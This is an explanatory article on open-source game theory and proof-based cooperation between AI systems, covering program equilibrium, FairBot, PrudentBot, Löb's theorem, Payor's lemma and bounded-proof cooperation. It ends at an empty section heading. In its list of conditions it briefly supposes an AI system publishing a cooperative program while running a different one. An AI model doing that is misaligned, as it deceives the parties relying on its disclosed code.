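# Could superintelligences prove their future behaviour to one another, and what would that mean for cooperation?

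## What it means to prove future conduct

Two AI systems that act for different owners may both gain from a bargain that neither can enforce. Suppose each runs a large data centre and could lend its spare computing capacity during the other's busiest hours. Both do better if both lend, but each does better still by borrowing and never lending. If each must decide before it sees what the other does, a promise to lend gives little assurance. People in this position usually use a contract. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning. Such a contract would also work for AI systems wherever somebody can make the defaulter pay, but two superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) might not be subject to any authority that could do so.

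A program can read another program's code and, in some cases, prove what it will do before committing to an action of its own, which people can't do with one another. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the term "open-source game theory" for the study of games between programs that can read each other's code. Whether advanced AI systems could use proof in place of trust depends on logic, on how much computation the proofs require and on practical questions about hardware.

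### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. In the data-centre case, to cooperate is to lend and to defect is to refuse. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are:

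| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second player cooperates, the first earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns one more either way, so both players defect and get 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers this the most powerful of three arguments for defecting. The others are that defection has the better worst case and that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. If the game is played a fixed number of times, both players still defect in every round. They defect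 in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperating in the round before it can't win later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

This reasoning assumes that the other player's choice is fixed, whatever one does. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that defection dominates if the players are opaque to each other. The assumption can fail if a player's choice depends on what it can see of its opponent.

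*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) made this precise. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program may use the other's code in any way. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mentions one that cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a". A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that ignore each other's code and always defect still form such a pair, so reading code adds better equilibria but does not remove mutual defection.

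### CliqueBot

The simplest program that reaches cooperation compares the text of its opponent's code with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If the second player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the first player's CliqueBot defects. The second player then earns 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Switching therefore lowers either player's payoff from 2 to at most 0, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

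It is not obvious that a program can contain a full copy of itself to compare against, since the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Howard got round this with a program in two parts, the second of which quotes the first. To test an opponent, the program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the remainder is the same passage in quotation marks. His version in the BASIC language takes 37 lines. He then imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five of a program that always defects, each playing every other once. On the payoffs above, each defector would finish with 0 and each self-recogniser with 8, all of it earned from its four twins. (Howard's own payoffs were slightly different, and his scores were 9 and 13.)

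The weakness appears when the two players write their programs separately. Suppose the second player's version has an extra space before the word "else", which doesn't affect how the program runs. Each program compares the two files, finds a difference and defects, so both players get 0 although both wanted to cooperate. In Oesterheld's example, one player writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate" and the other puts the clauses in the opposite order. Howard pointed out in 1988 that a population of such programs would split into types that cooperate internally and defect against all the others over minute differences, which he thought "scarcely unknown in the real world".

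This problem has partial solutions. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the game, so that two programs could differ in everything else. A program could also carry a list of approved opponents, though Barasz and colleagues object that somebody must then choose the cooperators beforehand, outside the program. Oesterheld points out that players who can talk first can agree on a program text. That may be enough for a one-off deal between two willing parties, but it is much less plausible for large AI systems that different developers built at different times, whose code will have little in common. Such systems would need to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. FairBot, for instance, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it.

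### Track record, prediction and proof

A formal proof is only one reason to expect cooperation from somebody, and it is the least familiar one.

The ordinary reason to trust another party's future conduct is its track record. When the same players meet repeatedly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this kind, in which programs played each other about 200 times. One program tried to tell from its opponent's first 56 moves whether it was playing a copy of itself, which reading the opponent's code would have shown immediately. A track record also covers only past conduct, so a system that plans to defect once, when the stakes are highest, can keep a spotless record until then.

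Prediction relies on other evidence, such as tests, a partial reading of the code, or similarity between the agents. According to Howard, Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum, so each can treat mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only possible outcomes and choose the better one. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, to say the least, that similar minds are enough for this. Oesterheld thinks people can rarely tell how similar they are to one another, whereas the similarity of two copies of one language model is hardly in doubt. Any prediction leaves some doubt, but cooperating can still be the better choice. Suppose mutual cooperation yields 2, lone cooperation yields −1, and the only alternative to cooperating is mutual defection, which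 yields 0. Cooperating with a partner who reciprocates with probability *p* then yields 3*p* − 1 on average, which is better than mutual defection if *p* exceeds one third. If lone cooperation yielded −1,000 instead, *p* would have to exceed 99.8 per cent.

A formal proof is a derivation from stated axioms in which a machine can check every step. Critch and colleagues separate proof checking from proof search. A proof checker takes a candidate proof and a claim about the opponent's program, and tests whether the candidate proves the claim. A proof search generates candidates and passes each one to the checker. In their simplest version, the search goes through all strings of characters in alphabetical order. Finding a proof can take enormous effort even though checking it is routine. A system can therefore accept a proof from any source, even a rival it deeply distrusts, provided that it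 trusts its own checker.

An agent that relies on a proof must also trust the axioms behind it. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and the safety of any program that acts on proofs depends on this. Critch and colleagues show that no opponent can exploit a program that cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the program cooperates, it has found such a proof, and if the proof system is sound, what it proved is true, so the opponent cooperates too. Without soundness, the program could correctly derive a false statement from the axioms, cooperate with an opponent that defects, and get a payoff of −1. Levine's result explicitly assumes that Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) proves only true facts about what the programs in question do. Almost no mathematician doubts this, but the confidence has to come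 from outside the system, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent. The software that checks the proof may also have bugs.

Such a proof establishes that a program's source code, run on a given input according to the rules of its language, returns "cooperate". Within these limits it is stronger than any amount of testing, because a single proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to try. It does not establish that any machine is running that code, that the hardware works, or that the owner will leave the program in place tomorrow. It also does not establish that anyone will act on the output. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs only determines which actions they select, and need not have the authority to carry them out.

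The statement may also fall short of what the parties meant. Levine describes a hypothetical tool that returns a correct proof of something weaker than its user intended. The data-centre bargain could fail in the same way if a program provably lent capacity every day, but only at an hour when the borrower had no use for it.

### From an unpublished paper to superintelligence

Several people found the copy-recognising program independently. The economist Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard learned of only as his own paper was going to press. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers (a program's text encoded as one whole number) written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced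 the name "program equilibrium" and a general theorem about which outcomes such equilibria can reach.

The application to superintelligence came from LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI. Dai (2009) discussed the single-round game there in April of that year, in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. The players in the forum's discussions were often superintelligences, and one suggestion was that such a system could secure cooperation by showing that its conduct satisfies the rule "I'll cooperate if and only if you do". To show this, the system needs some way to specify what it does and prove it. A later post, *AI cooperation in practice*, turned a rule of this sort into a puzzle about two programs that search for proofs about each other, possibly in different proof systems. It also raised the question of whether a human-made AI and an alien one would cooperate.

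The forum's members did not at first know about the earlier academic work. In 2012, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* reported that its author had come across Tennenholtz's paper by accident, after two deliberate searches of the literature had missed it. Cooperation between matching copies had therefore already been studied, but the post's author knew of no academic work on cooperation through mutual proof, which appears to have been new.

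### Five conditions

Tennenholtz's version of the game makes things easy for the players. The programs are a few lines long and contain no loops, so anyone can work out what they do. One computer receives both programs, shows each to the other and runs them, so the program shown must be the one that runs, and the game ends before anyone could replace it. Both players also somehow arrive at the same program. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) describe full access to each other's source code as a limiting case. Two AI systems on separate machines, whose dealings continue beyond a single decision, would have to secure five things for themselves. Serious doubt about any of the first four would leave them with a prediction instead of a proof.

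1. A proof of the behaviour exists. For a four-line program it plainly does. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers set by training, and it is far from clear what anyone can prove about those.
2. The parties can afford to find it. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that searches only proofs of up to ten characters and so fails to establish even that an opponent built always to defect will defect.
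3. The disclosed program is the one in control. A system could publish a cooperative program and run another.
4. That program stays in control. The system may go on learning, rewrite itself or build a successor, meaning a later program that acts in its place, and a theorem about the old code need not hold for the new.
5. The parties agree on terms. The Prisoner's Dilemma offers one obvious bargain, 2 each. Two data centres would have to settle how much capacity each lends, at which hours, and what counts as a breach, and each would prefer different answers.

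## Löb's theorem and cooperation by mutual proof

The version of FairBot that Barasz and colleagues study cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. CooperateBot always cooperates, and the proof of this is very short, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so if PA is sound, there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects.

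The outcome is much less clear when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This rule doesn't seem to settle the matter, because if each program cooperates exactly when the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect without contradiction. A proof that FairBot 2 will cooperate also seems to need a proof inside it that FairBot 1 will, which needs another proof about FairBot 2, and so on without end. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, observe that no proof of limited length could contain such a regress, so one might expect both programs to defect.

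They cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues date the draft to 2012 in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with Slepnev's permission. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s about what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs.

### Provability as a statement about numbers

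PA is a theory of whole numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, which one can encode as a whole number, so "some number encodes a valid PA proof of φ" is a statement about whole numbers that PA proofs can use like any other. Logicians abbreviate it as □φ. Levine distinguishes □φ, which is a sentence inside the system, from the statement that PA proves φ, which a mathematician makes about PA from outside. A badly chosen system could prove □φ even when no proof of φ exists.

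The logician Martin Löb identified three facts about □ that are enough for most reasoning about provability. Below, "→" means "if … then" and "↔" means "if and only if".

- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA also proves □A. Checking a finite proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any such calculation.
- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one can join them and add a line to get a proof of B.
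- Internal necessitation: PA proves □A → □□A. This is the argument for necessitation, carried out within PA.

The formula □A → A means that if A is provable, then A is true. Anyone who considers PA sound accepts every statement of this form, but it is not a fourth rule, because Löb's theorem shows that PA itself proves □A → A only when it already proves A.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

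According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and shown that PA cannot prove it. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence B that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves B ↔ □B. Löb showed three years later that it does, since B ↔ □B includes □B → B and the theorem then yields B.

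To prove the theorem, take any φ for which PA proves □φ → φ. For any property that arithmetic can express, Gödel's diagonalization lemma gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. (CliqueBot refers to its own text by a similar trick.) So there is a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The diagonalization lemma provides this.
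2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). This is necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Distribution turns line 2 into this.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Distribution applies again, to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is internal necessitation.
6. □ψ → □φ. Given □ψ, line 5 supplies the □□ψ that line 4 needs.
7. □ψ → φ. Line 6 leads to □φ, and the assumption □φ → φ leads from there to φ.
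8. ψ. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so ψ follows.
9. □ψ. This is necessitation, applied to line 8.
10. φ. Lines 7 and 9 give this.

The proof uses the assumption about φ only at line 7. If ψ had been "if this sentence is true, then φ", the step from "φ is true" to φ would have needed no assumption, and the argument could have proved any statement. This is Curry's paradox. PA avoids the paradox because it does not generally allow the step from □φ to φ.

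If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, so if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if PA is consistent, it also cannot prove even one statement to be unprovable in PA, since that would prove its consistency.

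Löb's theorem is therefore usually seen as a limitation, and it also makes it hard for an AI system to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. But it is useful for FairBot, because a program can be written so that □φ → φ is true of it.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two programs need not have the same text. PA proves the following:

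1. □A → B. If a proof of A exists, FairBot 2's search reaches it sooner or later, and FairBot 2 then cooperates.
2. □B → A. The same holds for FairBot 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). Line 3 leads to □A and □B, and lines 1 and 2 lead from these to B and A.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and each earns 2.

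Neither program runs the other or waits for it to move, so they don't get stuck in a regress. Each searches the same list of possible proofs, and whether that list contains a proof of A is a fact of arithmetic that was settled before either program started. The proof uses ψ, which here reads "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate", rather than the chain "FairBot 1 proves that FairBot 2 proves that …". Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the theory of programs that prove things about each other in the proof checker Lean. According to Levine, their software also writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs automatically.

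FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other program cooperates. Mutual defection looked equally consistent because the puzzle treated this rule as "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates". Both FairBots would defect only if there were no proof of A and no proof of B, and line 5 shows that both proofs exist. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the fact that FairBot needs a positive reason to cooperate but none to defect. Suppose instead that two programs defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. If A and B now stand for "defects" instead of "cooperates", the same five lines prove that both programs defect. Programmers who want cooperation therefore have to make cooperation the action that needs a proof.

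FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it is also unexploitable as long as PA is sound. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and the only higher payoff is the 3 for defecting against a cooperator, which no program can get from FairBot. A player who submits FairBot also never gets less than 0, which is DefectBot's worst payoff.

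Still, the theorem only covers what happens once both players have submitted such programs. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single round, and answer "no, not yet", because the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and the computations might take intractably long. FairBot as defined here searches forever if no proof exists, but a version that limits its proof search also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough.

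### Different languages and different axioms

The five-line proof relies on only two facts about the programs, □A → B and □B → A. Two FairBots could therefore cooperate even if one were written in Python and the other in a language that the first one's designers had never seen, provided that PA can prove from each program's source code that it cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. An extra space in the source code, which broke cooperation between two CliqueBots, would not stop two FairBots from cooperating.

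The two FairBots don't need the same axioms. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and suppose FairBot 1 looks for proofs in PA+1 and FairBot 2 in PA. PA+1 proves everything that PA proves, so a PA proof of B is still enough to make FairBot 1 cooperate. With □ standing for provability in PA, both □A → B and □B → A still hold, and the argument works as before. The general condition, given by Barasz and colleagues, is that Löb's theorem applies to some common system, each FairBot's system proves everything the common system proves, and the common system can prove that each of them does.

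Two systems can meet this condition and still contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that uses PA together with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. It cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1, because the proof they need uses only axioms that the two systems share.

The false axiom does make that FairBot unsafe against other opponents. One such opponent is a program that cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA. No contradiction exists, so the program never cooperates. But the false axiom immediately implies that it does cooperate, so this FairBot would cooperate with it and get −1. A shared core of axioms is enough for two systems to cooperate, but each player's safety depends on whether its own axioms are sound.

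### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, though they recognise that some people will see it as a virtue. They give the example of a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, which would give it a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but this is very unlikely. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends. They add that the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma if the person cared about the virus as much as about healthy friends. The payoffs already include whatever concern a player has for the other side, so an operator who would be sorry to take capacity from a data centre that lends to everybody,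 and give none back, is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma with it.

PrudentBot is their improved program. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

DefectBot doesn't have to be present, because PrudentBot only works out how X would treat it. The result shows whether X's cooperation depends on what its opponent does. The table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent.

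| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the others. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that a FairBot paired with a PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the two players could not both gain even if they changed their programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain if they both switched to cooperating.

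The check against DefectBot has to use a stronger system than PA because FairBot and PrudentBot defect when no proof of cooperation exists. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires proving that PA contains no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. The claim about PrudentBot thus follows from the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove and which PA+1 has as an axiom. If both of PrudentBot's checks used PA, a PrudentBot facing its copy could never confirm that the copy defects against DefectBot, and the two would defect against each other. With PA+1, the check succeeds, and PA can verify this. That leaves only the conditions □A → B and □B → A, and Löb's theorem gives cooperation as before.

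PrudentBot remains unexploitable because it still needs a PA proof that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues add that using a system much stronger than PA+1 for the DefectBot check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) treats this dependence on axioms as a practical weakness of cooperation through Löb's theorem. If one is confident that both PA and PA+1 are sound, it shouldn't matter much which one a program uses, yet the choice can decide whether two programs cooperate. This is consistent with the earlier result about FairBots with different axioms, because those FairBots need only a proof that some search succeeds, which PA can supply, while PrudentBot also needs a proof that some search fails.

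### Modal agents and how to compute their matches

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. Its rule can be written as a formula in which every mention of the opponent's action is inside a □. FairBot's formula is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot). CooperateBot, whose formula is always true, and DefectBot, whose formula is always false, are also modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two opponents differently when their texts differ, even if they behave identically against everyone.

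Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs something like PrudentBot's test with an absent third party if it is to cooperate provably with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The agent has the same information about both opponents, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

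When two modal agents meet, each one's formula refers to the other's action, so the formulas form circular equations. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such equations have a solution. The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, and algorithms can compute it. No algorithm can decide in general what PA proves, but a computer can decide what is provable in GL, the logic of statements built only from □ and words such as "and", "not" and "if", named after Gödel and Löb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

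Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* (Arbital was an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment) refers to a procedure that uses possible worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P counts as true in a world if P is true in every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there. One then fills in the worlds in order. The entries eventually stop changing, and the value they settle on is what the program does. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection by the program named first.

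| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with both checks in PA, against its copy | C | D | D | D |

Two FairBots both cooperate in world 0. Each then cooperates in world 1 because the other cooperated in every lower world, and the same reasoning applies in every higher world. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates in world 0 only because there is no lower world to check. It defects from world 1 onwards because DefectBot defected in world 0. PrudentBot starts defecting against CooperateBot one world later than this, because its check of how CooperateBot plays against DefectBot assumes that PA is consistent, which is false in world 0. LaVictoire and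 colleagues wrote a Haskell program that works out such matches efficiently.

### No best program

Barasz and colleagues looked for a satisfactory definition of the "best" modal agent but didn't find one, even though matches between modal agents are easy to compute.

If an optimal program is one that does as well as possible against every opponent, then no program is optimal, because for any program X somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Modal agents cannot single out a program by its text, but they can single it out by its behaviour. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so a program can win TrollBot's cooperation only by being exploitable by DefectBot. Whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with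 one of them and defects against the other. PrudentBot therefore does not dominate FairBot against all modal agents, although Arbital's *Modal combat* says that it dominates FairBot. Against a program that cooperates only with those that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot would earn 2 and PrudentBot 0.

JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It therefore always acts as FairBot would against the same opponent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But other programs can easily exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else. A ranking based on matches between modal agents would therefore give FairBot and JustBot the same score, although only FairBot is safe from exploitation.

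There is also a limit on which cooperators any one modal agent can recognise. Barasz and colleagues define a family of slow cooperators called WaitFairBot, built so that only systems stronger than PA can prove that they cooperate. A number K sets how much stronger the system must be. For every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is some K beyond which it fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot, even though WaitFairBot was willing to cooperate.

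These results don't rule out a useful definition of optimality. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody would have much reason to build a TrollBot or a JustBot, but they could not define mathematically which agents one might expect to meet. According to a later comment on Arbital's page, the evidence points away from any deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents.

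### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is not the only route to a proof of cooperation. In 2023 Andrew Critch published a lemma by James Payor in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes six lines, each of which PA proves:

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation and distribution turn line 1 into this.
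3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. Line 2 leads from □x to □(□x → x), and line 3 leads from there to x.
5. □(□x → x). This is necessitation, applied to line 4.
6. x. Lines 3 and 5 give this.

A second post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. □(□x → x) means that the group has verified its own trustworthiness. By the lemma, if it is provable that the group cooperates when it has verified its own trustworthiness, then the group cooperates. Three programs can meet this condition if each cooperates when it can prove that everyone cooperates if all three programs' proof systems prove that everyone does. The programs may use different proof systems as long as each system extends PA.

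The proof doesn't need the specially constructed sentence ψ, because x already has the self-referential structure the argument needs. Critch counts about 6 lines for it, against about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. The proof also doesn't use internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma therefore holds even in K, the weakest of the standard logics for □.

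For two players, the corresponding program cooperates if and only if it can prove that, if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. In symbols, this is A ↔ □(□A → B), where A means that the program cooperates and B means that its opponent does. An "if … then" statement is also true when its "if" part is false, so one reader of Critch's post worried that the program would cooperate if it could prove that no proof of its own cooperation exists. It can't prove this, because PA, if consistent, never proves that anything is unprovable.

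A comment under the same post shows that the new program is unexploitable and close to FairBot. Suppose A holds. Then □(□A → B) holds, and by distribution □□A → □B. Since A is equivalent to a statement that begins with □, internal necessitation gives □A and then □□A, so □B follows. Conversely, if □B holds, then □(□A → B) also holds, and so does A. The program therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's rule. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor presents five related constructions and adds in a later note that they may be closer to Löb's theorem than he first thought.

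So as long as □ means provability in PA, Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof but no new behaviour. It could matter more if □ meant something weaker than proof, such as high confidence. According to *Comparing Payor and Löb*, Löb's theorem cannot carry over to probabilities, because someone can be nearly certain that their estimate of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. The post describes Payor's lemma as a more promising starting point, but does not yet derive a decision procedure from it for the probabilistic case.

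## Mutual proof with limited computing power

If its opponent is going to defect, the FairBot that Barasz and colleagues studied searches forever and never chooses an action. A real agent has to act at some point, so it must abandon some searches without an answer.

Bounded FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols, where k is its proof budget. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

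Like the original, bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot and is unexploitable, whatever its budget, if the proof system is sound. It cooperates with CooperateBot only if its budget is large enough for the proof to fit, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a budget exists. A single proof of fixed length establishes that CooperateBot cooperates with bounded FairBot for every budget k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and the number of digits grows far more slowly than k itself, so the whole proof fits once k is large enough.

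Rigorous proofs of simple facts can be long. Critch and colleagues allow up to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, for a proof that DefectBot defects, though they think a hardworking undergraduate could probably write such a proof by hand.

### Why two copies cooperate

When bounded FairBot plays a copy of itself, it cooperates only if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the copy, which runs the same program, will cooperate. In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

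Most of them pictured the same endless chain of proofs about proofs as with two unbounded FairBots. Working down to smaller budgets, as one works backwards through a repeated game, also fails, because a program with budget k never checks what it would do with a smaller one. Another mistake is to conclude that no short proof could determine the outcome because cooperation and defection both look consistent.

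The prediction is wrong if k is large enough, as Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; journal version 2019). Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

The bounded Löb theorem applies to a statement p[k] about a whole number k. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, then p[k] holds. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂.

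Critch and colleagues use the theorem with four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k characters.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- Given a proof of n characters, one can write another proof, at most c times as long for some constant c, that checks every step of the first.

The argument follows the proof of the ordinary theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses an intermediate budget g, which is much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k.

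1. Let ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k]".
2. Suppose ψ has such a proof. Checking it inside the system yields a proof that ψ's condition is met, and combining the two yields a proof of p[k]. Since checking costs little, this proof fits within k symbols.
3. By the theorem's hypothesis, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. So if ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, p[k] is true. But that is exactly what ψ asserts, so these steps prove ψ.
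4. One can write this proof of ψ once, with k as a variable. A particular k adds only its digits, so for large k the proof fits within g symbols. The condition in ψ therefore holds, and p[k] follows.

For two copies of bounded FairBot, let p[k] be the statement "bounded FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. The proof system can verify this from the source code, so the hypothesis of the theorem holds and both copies cooperate at every budget above the threshold. The proof doesn't follow the endless chain, and its length depends on the number of digits in k.

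Critch writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people had told him they expected such a result, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious of the claim. The logician Pavel Pudlák's earlier work on proof lengths did not quite apply, because p[k] refers to the limit on its own proofs.

Any two bounded FairBots cooperate, even with different budgets, if both budgets are above some threshold and each program adds a small allowance for the size of its opponent's code. Roughly speaking, a bounded FairBot also cooperates with any other program that always cooperates with those whose cooperation is easy to verify. But it defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse within the budget, and the cooperating program earns −1. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it rewards programs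 for being easy to verify.

The result also extends to programs that behave somewhat randomly. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. With a large enough budget and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 if q is 0.99.

### Defection by the same logic

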